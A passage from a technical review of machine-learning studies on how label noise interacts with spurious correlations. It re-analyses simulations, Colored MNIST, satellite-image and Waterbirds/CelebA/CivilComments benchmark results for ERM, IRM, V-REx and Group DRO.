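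The simulated data also violate the theorem's assumption that the signal classifies every example correctly. According to the appendix, one example in ten has a signal centred at 1 − y (0 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class) instead of at y. Even the best threshold on the signal then misclassifies about 7% of examples, so the data contain exceptions without any label noise.

### Whether more data repairs the harm

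| | Qiao and Low | Sanyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in training | γ = 0.99 | none |
| What changes at test time | error is measured in each group separately | the mean of the nuisance features moves against the model's weights |
| Penalty | small, on squared weights | L1 |
| Nuisance features | 3,000 | 299 |
| What grows with n | majority, minority and wrong labels, in proportion | correct and wrong labels, in proportion |
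| Effect of more noisy data | errors fall in both groups | accuracy rises on the training distribution and falls under the shift |

The difference in the test data matters most. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the nuisance features of a new example are independent of the learned weights, so their contributions to the score are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel. In the other simulation, the shift gives every contribution the same sign, so they add up. Each nuisance feature shifts by only 0.8 standard deviations, but if all 299 nuisance weights are about the same size, the total shift in the score is roughly 14 times the standard deviation of the features' usual combined random contribution.

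Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the shift and the direction that lowers the model's score fastest. When the angle was below 45 degrees and the labels were noisy, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy under the shift. The relation between the two accuracies became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

A shift in a random direction would almost always fall at that end of the range, because in 299 dimensions two random directions are nearly always within 10 degrees of perpendicular. Sanyal and colleagues reply that an exactly perpendicular shift is very unlikely and that even slight alignment is enough for their theorem. But a small A must be offset by more or larger nuisance weights. The weights that memorise wrong labels also depend on accidental details of the training set, and there is no obvious reason why a natural change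 in the data would align with them, although an adversary who knows the weights could produce a shift that does.

The type of penalty probably does not explain the disagreement. An L1 penalty limits the same sum that makes the model vulnerable to the shift, so a penalty on squared weights should leave the model more vulnerable.

How the penalty scales with n may matter more. Qiao and Low average their loss over the examples, which keeps the balance between loss and penalty the same as n grows. Sanyal and colleagues use a penalty coefficient of 0.1. If their loss were also an average, this penalty would set every nuisance weight to zero at n = 300, because the gradient of the loss for a typical nuisance weight would be only about 0.007. Their loss must therefore be a sum over the examples, so a fixed penalty becomes weaker relative to the loss as n grows. Part of the growth in their nuisance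 weights may come from this weaker regularisation. Comparing dataset sizes at several fixed penalty strengths does not remove this effect.

Qiao and Low's result depends on the minority growing with the training set. At γ = 0.99, raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of exceptions from ten to 100. If all the new examples came from the majority, γ would rise instead. In the original worked example, the minority score can be written as

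m = (1 − 2η) · k_min/(k_min + S/2)

where k_min is the number of minority examples. Adding majority examples leaves this score unchanged. It also adds wrong labels to memorise, so the minority error rises. So "more data" helps in that example only if it includes more exceptions to the shortcut.

As far as the descriptions show, both simulations also keep the number of nuisance features fixed, so with enough data the models are no longer overparameterised. A linear model with 3,010 weights can't usually fit purely random labels for more than about 6,000 examples. Some of the improvement that Qiao and Low found may come from approaching or passing the point where the model can no longer memorise all its training examples. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the nuisance weights must also shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n once n is far larger than 300, and accuracy under the shift should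 then recover.

A model that grows with the data can go on memorising. In the worked example, the minority error still fell when n and the number of nuisance features rose together. But if S and the noise rate stay fixed, the squared norm of the nuisance weights then grows in proportion to n. A shift that moves each nuisance feature against the model's weights, by a fixed fraction of the feature's standard deviation, therefore changes the score by an amount that grows like √n. More data could thus reduce the minority error, as Qiao and Low found, and also make the model more vulnerable to the kind of shift that Sanyal and colleagues tested.

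## Altered image datasets: adding noise to a known shortcut

In the simulations, the model received the invariant and spurious features directly as numbers. With altered image datasets, a network has to learn its features from pixels, and researchers can still control γ and η just as precisely. Colored MNIST is the usual choice, and ERM's accuracy on it falls steeply as the noise rate rises. Much of that fall would occur even with unlimited data, because colour becomes a better predictor of the noisy label than the digit is. An experiment on satellite images appears to avoid this problem.

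### Colored MNIST as the noise rate rises

Qiao and Low trained small convolutional networks on the usual version of Colored MNIST, whose training data is split into two halves called environments. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data. Each network trained for 5,000 steps without data augmentation or early stopping. For every method, they ran three trials of 20 hyperparameter settings and chose among the finished networks using a small validation set from the test distribution. This choice favours networks that ignore colour, so a user with only the training data would probably get worse results.

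They compared ERM with methods that use labels showing which environment each image comes from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalise a model that behaves differently in the two environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever environment has the higher loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of flipped training labels that the ERM network reproduces.

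| Noise rate η | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx | IRM | Flipped labels fitted by ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 26.6 |
| 0.10 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 31.7 |
| 0.15 | 63.1 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 53.7 |
| 0.25 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 57.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

Without label noise, the methods perform almost equally, even though colour matches 85% of the training labels. At 25% noise, IRM is 34 points ahead of ERM, but this advantage does not carry over to real photographs. Knowing the environments is not enough by itself, since CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments, and Fish, which aligns gradients across them, score only 37.2% and 37.7% at this noise rate. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and uses no environment penalty, scores 24.7%.

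### Which label the colours follow

The meaning of these results depends on whether the colours follow the digit's true class or its recorded label. In the original dataset they follow the recorded label, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) confirms. The appendix of Qiao and Low suggests the same, since it lists 25% label noise as the default and reports that colour alone gives 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy in the three environments. If the colours had followed the true class, the flips would have lowered colour's average accuracy in the training environments from 85% to 67.5%. But the appendix's percentages could also describe the data before any noise, because the main text describes adding noise to the training environments.

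The published averages indicate that the test labels are clean, or nearly so. IRM's average of 73.2% has a standard error of 9.1 points over three trials, so at least one trial scored above 80%. With 25% noise in the test labels, a model that read every digit correctly would score only 75%, the figure that *Fishr* (2021), a paper on another invariance penalty, gives as the ideal for the standard version.

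With clean test labels, digit and colour indicate the same class in 10% of the test images and conflict in the other 90%. If the network follows the digit in a share q of the conflicts, its test accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9q, so q can be calculated from the reported accuracy. If colour follows the recorded label in training, it matches a flipped label 85% of the time, and the network should fit a share 0.85(1 − q) of the flipped labels by colour alone, without memorising them. If colour follows the true class, that share is only 0.15(1 − q).

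| Method, η = 0.25 | Conflicts decided by colour | Expected fit if colour follows the recorded label | Expected fit if colour follows the true class | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 30% | 25% | 4% | 26.8% |
| V-REx | 47% | 40% | 7% | 41.2% |
| Group DRO | 57% | 49% | 9% | 54.5% |
| ERM | 67% | 57% | 10% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 84% | 71% | 13% | 77.7% |

The third column is close to the reported figures for four of the five methods. At the lower noise rates, the same formula predicts the reported figures for V-REx and Group DRO to within three points. The calculation simplifies by attributing every error on a conflicting image to colour, but such close agreement would be unlikely if the colours followed the true class, so the label noise was almost certainly added before the colours were assigned.

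The table also shows that most of the difference in how well the methods fit the flipped labels comes from how much they use colour. Colour accounts for nearly all the flipped labels that IRM and V-REx fit, while ERM fits about 17 points more than colour explains. Qiao and Low use the reported fit as a measure of memorisation and conclude that ERM memorises more than IRM and V-REx. ERM probably does memorise more, but by less than the difference in fit suggests.

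### What unlimited data would do

At η = 0.25, colour predicts the recorded label better than the digit does, as shown earlier. With unlimited data, the classifier that minimises average error would therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree, and would score 10% on the test set. The trained ERM network scores 39.5%, so it relies on colour less than that classifier would. Its failure at 25% noise is therefore not evidence that overparameterisation is the cause.

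A regression example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a formula for the same effect. The target y is a feature x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second feature x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, least squares puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on x₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on x₂. As σ² rises from 1 to 10, the weight on the shortcut x₂ rises from 0.50 to 0.91, because noise in the target makes a feature computed from the target more useful.

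Noise rates below η = 0.15 are more informative because the digit is the better predictor there, and a classifier trained on unlimited data would use it and score close to 100%. ERM scores 89.2% at η = 0.05 and 77.8% at η = 0.10, compared with 97.1% without noise. Ambiguous handwriting explains little of this loss. At η = 0.10, the ideal classifier would use colour over the digit only when the digit's class was less than about 94% certain, and few of these digits are that hard to read. Training on finite data must account for most of the rest.

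These runs do not show whether network size matters. Qiao and Low did not compare networks of different sizes, and after 5,000 steps the ERM networks at these two noise rates reproduced less than a third of the flipped labels, so they were far from interpolating. A network that learns colour first and has not finished learning shape would produce similar numbers. A cleaner test would colour each digit by its true class and flip the labels afterwards. At the same rates, colour would match 67.5% of the recorded labels and the digit's shape would match 75%, so any preference for colour would have to come from training.

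### How the IRM penalty works

IRM splits the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) subject to w minimising Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over w̄, for every e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Because each constraint is itself an optimisation problem, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, Φ produces the score itself and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1:

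minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

If multiplying all scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative in that environment is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty.

On Colored MNIST at 25% noise, a classifier that uses only colour incurs this penalty. The score that minimises its pooled loss is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. This is too low for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too high for the one where it is right 80% of the time, so the derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087 respectively. Their squares are small, but λ is usually very large. *Fishr* lists a value of about 91,000 for the original experiment, found by random search, which makes the penalty about 1,370, while the losses are below 1. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time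 in both environments, so a score of ln 3 = 1.10 minimises the loss in both and the penalty is zero.

### Where the gradient reverses

The penalty also affects memorisation, and Qiao and Low analyse this with a single training example. Let s be its score, measured so that a positive score favours the recorded label, and let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) be the probability that the model gives that label. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to s is p − 1. The penalty is λs²(p − 1)², and its derivative is

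2λs(p − 1) · [(p − 1) + sp(1 − p)]

Both derivatives contain the factor p − 1. The IRMv1 gradient is therefore the ERM gradient multiplied by

α = 1 − 2λs(1 − p)(1 − sp)

When α is negative, gradient descent lowers the score that ERM would raise. In the formula, the factor 1 − sp changes sign at a score of about 1.28, so α can be negative only below that point. For λ = 100, it is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.26, or confidence between just over 50% and 78%. This barrier is more limited than the one Qiao and Low describe, in which α turns negative once the score passes a threshold and keeps the model from fitting noisy examples with high confidence. Above the barrier, α is larger than 1 (about 54 at a score of 3), and the penalty pushes the model to fit the example even more confidently. For λ below about 3.8, there is no barrier.

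The single-example formula also leaves out the averaging in IRMv1, which takes the mean over an environment before squaring. Write Gₑ for the derivative inside the penalty. The coefficient for one example becomes

α = 1 + 2λGₑ(1 − sp)

and depends on what the model does with all the other examples. Take the digit-only classifier again, with a score of 1.10 on correctly labelled images, −1.10 on flipped ones and Gₑ = 0. Each flipped label that it memorises makes it more accurate, so its scores are now too cautious for its accuracy and Gₑ falls below zero. Suppose that memorising an image raises its score from −1.10 to 1.10. At λ = 100, the gradient on the remaining flipped images reverses once the network has memorised about 1.4% of them. The penalty thus acts early, while the network has memorised only a few images.

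V-REx penalises differences in loss directly. With m environments and R̄ for their average loss, it minimises

R̄ + λ · (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²

and its gradient is

(1/m) Σₑ [1 + 2λ(Rₑ − R̄)] ∇Rₑ

An environment whose loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the average gets a negative coefficient, so training raises its loss. At λ = 100, this margin is 0.005. The colour-only classifier has losses of 0.336 and 0.509, which give coefficients of about −16 and +18. The digit-only classifier has a loss of 0.562 in both environments, so it trains as it would under ERM.

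Qiao and Low suggest that memorisation lowers the loss of one environment at a time, so V-REx keeps undoing it. But if the network memorises flipped labels at the same rate in both environments, the losses stay equal and the penalty does not prevent memorisation. V-REx's direct effect is on the network's use of colour, which fits the earlier finding that colour explains almost all the flipped labels the network reproduces under V-REx.

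### Why Group DRO resists only for a time

Group DRO minimises maxₑ Rₑ, so training concentrates on the environment with the higher loss, which slows memorisation in the other. But memorising a flipped label never raises the objective, and once the network has fitted every label, both losses and their maximum are close to zero. When Qiao and Low extended training at 25% noise to 20,000 steps, ERM, Mixup and Group DRO went on to memorise the noisy labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties avoided severe memorisation.

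Even without memorisation, Group DRO would help little at this noise rate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the worst loss over environments gives a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Whatever the weights, colour agrees with the recorded label between 80% and 90% of the time on Colored MNIST, which is more often than the digit's 75%. At 15% noise the weights can help, because the digit agrees with the label 85% of the time, more often than colour does in the environment with 80% colour agreement. At that noise rate, Group DRO is 12 points ahead of ERM.

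IRM and V-REx do not rule out a complete fit either. A network that memorises every label with high confidence has a loss near zero in each environment, so its losses are nearly equal and rescaling its scores would barely reduce them. All the penalties therefore nearly vanish. The path that training takes keeps the network from reaching such a fit, which is also why these results are compatible with the theorem of Wald and colleagues, in which every classifier that interpolates with a sufficient margin fails.

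### Later measurements on Colored MNIST

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) varies the correlation strength instead of the noise rate. Several methods in its comparison level off at 73% to 74% accuracy, so the labels probably have the usual 25% noise.

| Correlation strength γ | ERM, worst-group accuracy | Group DRO, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
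| 0.80 | 30.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 72.7% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.99 | 8.5% | 38.7% |

ERM's accuracy is already near its floor at γ = 0.90, as expected when colour predicts the noisy label much better than the digit does. Group DRO's high accuracy up to γ = 0.95 suggests that the groups here are combinations of label and colour. Giving such groups equal weight makes colour uninformative, so with unlimited data Group DRO should follow the digit at any γ below 1. Its collapse at 0.99 must therefore come from the small number of training examples that break the correlation. Resampling the data gives similar results, with a worst-group accuracy of 70.7% at γ = 0.95 and 45.4% at 0.99.

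*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) ranks the methods in the same order as Qiao and Low but rates IRM less favourably. Its estimates of the highest risk each classifier could face in a new setting where the colours are assigned differently are about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for Group DRO and 0.65 for IRM. With 25% label noise, a classifier that used only the digit would have an error of 0.25 in any such setting, so by this measure IRM still relies heavily on colour. The difference from Qiao and Low's result may come partly from model selection, since they chose their networks with data from the test distribution.

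### When accuracy in training conditions stops predicting accuracy elsewhere

Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether the reversed accuracy relation from their simulation appeared on Colored MNIST. They trained three-layer networks between 16 and 2,048 units wide to zero training error. The shifted test set had clean labels and a weaker link between label and colour. At low noise rates, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together across networks, but at high noise rates, the networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the shifted data.

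The order of noise and shortcut may be enough to produce this reversal. Suppose again that a network follows the digit in a share q of conflicts, and that in-distribution accuracy counts the recorded labels. It equals

γ + (1 − γ − η)q

while accuracy on the shifted data rises with q. Below η = 1 − γ, relying more on the digit improves both accuracies. Above it, relying more on the digit improves one and lowers the other, and a set of networks that differ only in q would show a negative relation without memorising anything.

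The value of this threshold in the experiment is unclear. According to the appendix, label and colour are correlated in a fraction 0.35 of the examples in one training domain and 0.7 in the other. If these are agreement rates, their average is 0.525 and the relation should reverse only above η = 0.475. If the other examples have random colours, the average agreement is about 0.76 and the threshold is about 0.24.

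### Satellite images with a region shortcut

Sanyal and colleagues' second experiment uses FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite image collection Functional Map of the World in which the region where an image was taken predicts what it shows. They kept five classes and paired each with one region, for example places of worship with Africa and smokestacks with Europe. In the training set, 90% of the images follow the pairing. They then gave half of the images a wrong label. The true class is still the most common label for each kind of object. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, each of the other four classes gets one eighth of the labels. With only two classes, this much noise would leave no information in the labels.

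The region belongs to the photograph, and the pairing appears to be based on the original labels, so the noise comes after the shortcut. Predicting from the object would match the recorded label 50% of the time, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 46.25% for predicting from the region. With unlimited data the object is the better predictor, so the objection to Colored MNIST does not apply.

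The networks were ResNets of four depths and a DenseNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 models (nearly 400, according to the appendix), varying the learning rate, weight penalty and width. They present the results as plots, without correlation coefficients.

| Training data | Fit to the training labels | Relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
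|---|---|---|
| Region shortcut, 50% noise | complete | negative |
| Region shortcut, no noise | complete | positive |
| Region shortcut, 50% noise | incomplete | positive, but weaker than without noise |
| No region shortcut, noisy labels | not stated | almost none |

In these data, the reversal required the shortcut, the noise and a complete fit to the noisy labels. This result is closer to the theory in which noise is added after the shortcut than any Colored MNIST result is, because a large model does badly under a shift even though the shortcut is the worse predictor.

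The comparison between complete and incomplete fits is harder to interpret than the one between noisy and clean labels. The incomplete fits resulted from early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller width, each of which could itself affect accuracy on the shifted test set. The images in that set were taken after a cut-off date, so they may have changed along with the link between region and class.

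The plots do not show how a complete fit produces the reversal. Sanyal and colleagues argue from their linear model that memorised labels could make predictions fragile when nuisance features shift. But that explanation does not require a shortcut, and without the shortcut the relation was absent rather than reversed. Fitting wrong labels may instead damage what the network learns about objects. Region predicts the correct class for 90% of images in training conditions, so a network that recognises objects less reliably than that can improve its in-distribution accuracy by relying on region, but it loses accuracy when the pairing breaks. Measuring accuracy separately for images that follow the pairing and images that break it would help to distinguish these explanations.

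*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) extends the study of label noise under changing conditions to seven datasets and three types of noise. It finds that methods designed for noisy labels often overfit to the domains that are easiest to learn, because they treat differences between domains as labelling errors. It proposes comparing suspicious examples across domains, since a wrong label that looks plausible within one domain often stands out against examples from others.

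## Standard benchmarks and pretrained networks

On the standard benchmarks, the invariant feature is a bird's shape, a person's hair colour or the meaning of a comment. Networks usually start from weights pretrained on a large general dataset. Even with this pretraining, plain ERM is far less accurate on the worst group than on average. Jo and colleagues listed these accuracies in October 2026, taking baseline figures from earlier papers where they could.

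| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 92.1% |

CivilComments is a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. Its 16 groups pair each of the two labels with each of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as female, Muslim or black. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

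Groups this small barely affect the average error. On the Waterbirds dataset, misclassifying 37.4% of the waterbirds on land adds only 0.4 percentage points to the weighted average error.

Shortcuts account for more of the gap on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background scores 0% and 95%. The ERM networks do better on both measures, so they must recognise many birds whatever the background.

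In CelebA, only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the most accurate classifier using only gender would label everyone non-blond and be right for 85% of the training images. Low accuracy on blond men could therefore come partly from the rarity of blond hair. Comparing it with the accuracy on blond women would help to separate this effect from that of the correlation with gender.

Jo and colleagues conclude that CivilComments is closer to a case of class imbalance than Waterbirds or CelebA are. In their counts, the toxic share of training comments ranges from 9% for those that mention Christians to 31% for those that mention black people, so non-toxic comments are the majority for every identity.

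### How much the ERM figure varies

Waterbirds is the clearest test of a shortcut, but published ERM results on it differ by more than 40 points. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks until they fitted nearly all the training labels and averaged the results over the last ten passes through the data. At the other extreme, Qiao and Low searched 20 hyperparameter settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

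| Source | Model | Worst-group accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | networks trained to convergence | 39.5% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | logistic regression on fixed network features | about 56% |
| Jo and colleagues | baseline figure | 62.6% |
| Qiao and Low | ResNet-50, chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 81.5% |

The models also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of early stopping. But their accuracies fall in the order that the theory in the earlier sections would predict, and the networks trained to fit every training example have the lowest. The highest accuracy also depends on group labels in the validation set, which someone using ERM in practice may not have.

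Jo and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains mislabelled birds even without added noise, though they give no rate. Even a low rate could matter because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. If 1% of the landbirds were labelled as waterbirds, that would be about 37 training images, or 3.3% of the images labelled "waterbird". If the test set had the same error rate, a perfect classifier would score about 97% on waterbirds over land. Errors at that rate cannot explain an accuracy of 62.6%, but they make small differences between good methods hard to interpret.

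### Whether larger models do worse

Two research groups appeared to reach opposite conclusions about model size in 2020 and 2021. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10 networks of widths 1 to 96 on CelebA, reweighting the loss so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

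The Waterbirds experiment used a fixed ResNet-18 to turn each image into a list of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to random features of that list. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. Among models large enough to fit every training image, the lowest was 42.4%.

Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, and found that larger models trained with plain ERM never did noticeably worse on the worst group. The datasets included Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. Only 1,483 of the 205,357 training pairs combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

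Larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the error of a pretrained ResNet152 was about 18% lower than that of a ResNet18. Size made little difference for networks trained from random weights or on either CelebA task. Larger networks also learn better features during pretraining, so the gain may come from those features rather than from the extra capacity.

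The two results are consistent because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues also ran plain ERM, and at every model size its worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds, while the average error fell to 4.6% and 4.2% in the largest models. As in their simulation and Theorem 1, increasing model size removes the benefit of reweighting, which plain ERM does not have at any size.

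Strong regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models by keeping them from fitting the whole training set, but it did not fix ERM's poor worst-group performance.

How well the invariant feature predicts the label may also matter. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks on artificial points in two dimensions. Most of the data contained a correlation between two attributes, and the rest broke it. They sampled the two kinds in separate batches, which is a form of resampling. Larger networks relied less on the shortcut when the invariant feature determined the label through a complicated boundary. They relied on it more when the classes overlapped, so that no boundary could be perfect, especially if few examples broke the correlation.

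That distinction suggests that label noise could make extra capacity harmful rather than helpful, because wrong labels also make the invariant feature an imperfect predictor of the recorded label. Testing this on photographs would require varying model size and the noise rate together, which none of these experiments does. The networks are also small by current standards. Even in 2026, Jo and colleagues ran their own method on ResNet-50 and the base version of BERT.

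### Adding noise to the benchmarks

Qiao and Low flipped 10% or 25% of the training labels and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used two versions of each dataset.

In the first version, each of the four groups is an environment, and every training step draws equally from all four. The ERM runs also sample this way, so the background matches the original label in only half of the images drawn, and the resulting figures are not for plain ERM.

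The second version, marked with a plus sign, has two environments. Each contains half of the majority images, but one has twice as many minority images as the other. The two environments are almost equal in size, so drawing equally from both is close to plain ERM. The table gives ERM's worst-group accuracy, then its average accuracy.

| Dataset | No added noise | η = 0.10 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
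| Waterbirds, groups balanced | 86.7% / 91.9% | 61.4% / 63.6% | 48.8% / 50.3% |
| CelebA, groups balanced | 88.1% / 93.5% | 63.1% / 67.2% | 50.2% / 52.3% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% / 90.3% | 64.6% / 73.5% | 50.4% / 55.7% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% / 91.9% | 65.4% / 76.2% | 55.0% / 60.3% |

Ten per cent label noise lowers worst-group accuracy by about 25 points in both balanced versions, by 17 points on Waterbirds+ and by 6 on CelebA+. The results on text are similar. On the two-environment version of CivilComments, with groups based only on mentions of black people, ERM's worst-group accuracy falls from 69.2% to 59.8% and then to 52.5%.

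IRM and V-REx, the two invariance penalties that did best on Colored MNIST, have no consistent advantage over ERM here. At 10% noise, IRM is behind ERM on all four image datasets. V-REx is 2.0 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds+ and 4.5 ahead on CelebA+, but 2 to 3 points behind on the balanced versions. At 25% noise, V-REx is 5 points behind on CelebA+. Many of these differences could be due to chance, because each result comes from three trials and the standard errors are often between 1 and 2 points.

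The hyperparameter search was also limited. Qiao and Low point out that their Group DRO results fall well short of those its inventors reported, so the ranking of the methods might change with more tuning.

### Shortcut use or general damage

Worst-group accuracy can fall because the network follows the background more often or because it has become worse at classifying all images. Accuracy on majority images distinguishes these two causes, because following the background gives the right answer on those images.

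Suppose a network follows the background on a share b of the images, guesses at random on a share r, and recognises the bird on the rest. Let M be its accuracy on images whose background matches the bird and m its accuracy on the others. Then

M = 1 − r/2 and m = 1 − b − r/2

so b = M − m and r = 2(1 − M). More use of the shortcut lowers m and leaves M unchanged, while general damage lowers both by the same amount. The calculation needs separate accuracies for majority and minority images, which Qiao and Low do not report. Their averages do set limits on them.

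On balanced Waterbirds with 10% label noise, worst-group accuracy is 61.4% and average accuracy is only 63.6%, so no large group can be far above the average. Landbirds on land make up about 39% of the validation images. If their share of the test set is similar, the network classifies at most 67% of them correctly, compared with at least 86.7% before the noise was added. Relying on the background would have given the right answer for these majority images, so most of the fall in accuracy on balanced Waterbirds must be general damage.

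On Waterbirds+, it is less clear whether 10% label noise made the network rely more on the background. The share of predictions based on the background, b, can be at most twice the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which limits it to 18% both without noise and at η = 0.10. The share of random guesses, r, rises from at most 19% to at least 35%. Noise therefore certainly increased guessing, but it may also have increased use of the background, since b could have risen from a low value to near its limit. At η = 0.25, b is at most 11% and r is at least 78%, so the network is mostly guessing.

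The CelebA+ results are the reverse of what the theory predicts for a minority. At 10% noise, average accuracy falls by 15.7 points and worst-group accuracy by only 6.3. Blond men are less than 1% of the training and validation images, so if the test set has a similar mix, the average depends almost entirely on the other groups, which must have lost more accuracy than the worst group did.

Qiao and Low chose the models with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, which complicates all these comparisons because this rule can favour a poor classifier over a good one. For example, it would select a model that is right on 55% of every group over one that is right on 95% of the majority and 45% of the minority.

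Some of the averages suggest that this happened. On CelebA+ with 25% noise, the average accuracy is 60.3%, although a classifier that labelled every image non-blond would reach about 85% on the training mix. Such a classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero, so the selection rule would reject it. The same rule may have discarded ERM models that used the shortcut heavily and kept models that had learned little. The reported fall in average accuracy would then overstate the general damage and conceal some shortcut use.

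A clearer test would measure all four group accuracies at each noise rate, using a model chosen without group labels, such as the final checkpoint. If M stayed high while m fell, noise would have increased the model's reliance on the background. If both fell equally, that would suggest a general loss of accuracy.

### Testing on unseen domains

Qiao and Low also used four datasets, each with images from four sources. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photograph collections, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains images from wildlife cameras at four locations. In each experiment, they trained models on three sources and tested them on the fourth.

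ERM's average accuracy on PACS is 82.0% at 10% label noise and 74.5% at 25%. On VLCS it is 75.0% and 71.9%. IRM is less accurate in all four cases, and V-REx at best matches ERM. At 25% noise on PACS, nearly all of IRM's deficit comes from the sketches, where it scores 56.4% and ERM scores 69.3%. Mixup is usually the best of the five main methods.

These experiments have no runs without added noise, so they do not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. *Noise-Aware Generalization* includes runs without added noise for two of the datasets. It adds noise by replacing labels with those of particular other classes, and tests ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ERM, and SAGM, which favours solutions that stay accurate when the weights change slightly. The table gives accuracy on the training sources, then on the unseen source.

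| Dataset and method | No added noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ERM++ | 85.1% / 71.7% | 78.5% / 65.8% | 63.1% / 52.3% |
| OfficeHome, SAGM | 83.4% / 69.1% | 76.7% / 64.0% | 62.0% / 52.0% |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 85.9% / 47.5% | 75.9% / 45.0% | 56.1% / 30.6% |
| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 86.7% / 51.3% | 78.2% / 40.4% | 56.4% / 30.9% |

On OfficeHome, accuracy on the unseen source stays between 83% and 84% of accuracy on the training sources at every noise rate. On TerraIncognita, the ratio varies between 52% and 59% without a steady trend. If noise had made the networks rely more on features that work only in the training sources, the ratio should have fallen. A simpler explanation is that noise made the networks worse at recognition on all sources.

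These datasets are a weak test of shortcut use because nobody has identified the shortcut or measured γ. Qiao and Low argue that a correlation from the training sources will usually be missing from a new source, whereas the test groups in Waterbirds reverse it. They also suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that learning a different shortcut for each of several sources could be harder than learning the invariant feature once. *Noise-Aware Generalization* uses PACS and VLCS as examples of naturally occurring label noise, so the labels are not clean to begin with.

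Much larger pretrained models score well on some of these datasets, but their scores are hard to interpret. *Noise-Aware Generalization* cites evidence that large multimodal models achieve high accuracy on VLCS and OfficeHome largely because their training data included test images. This problem is much smaller for TerraIncognita, where some of the paper's ResNet-50 baselines beat GPT-4V by up to 15%. GPT-4V was released in 2023, so this comparison is weak evidence about models from 2026. Overall accuracy on an unseen source also doesn't show whether a model uses a shortcut.

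### Why the Colored MNIST result does not carry over

At 25% noise, IRM was 34 points ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST but 2.6 points behind it on Waterbirds+. Qiao and Low offer three explanations.

Pretraining and data augmentation shorten training, so the network has less time to memorise wrong labels. At 10% label noise, the ERM network reproduced 28.3% of the flipped training labels on Waterbirds+ and 33.4% on balanced Waterbirds, similar to the 31.7% on Colored MNIST. At 25% noise, it reproduced 35.1% on Waterbirds+ and 58.4% on balanced Waterbirds, compared with 74.5% on Colored MNIST.

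Even these figures overstate memorisation, since a network also reproduces a flipped label whenever it misclassifies the image. On Waterbirds+ at 10% noise, the network misclassifies 26.5% of the test images, which would account for almost all of the 28.3%. Misclassification would also account for most of the reproduced labels in the other Waterbirds runs, except perhaps at 25% noise on the balanced version.

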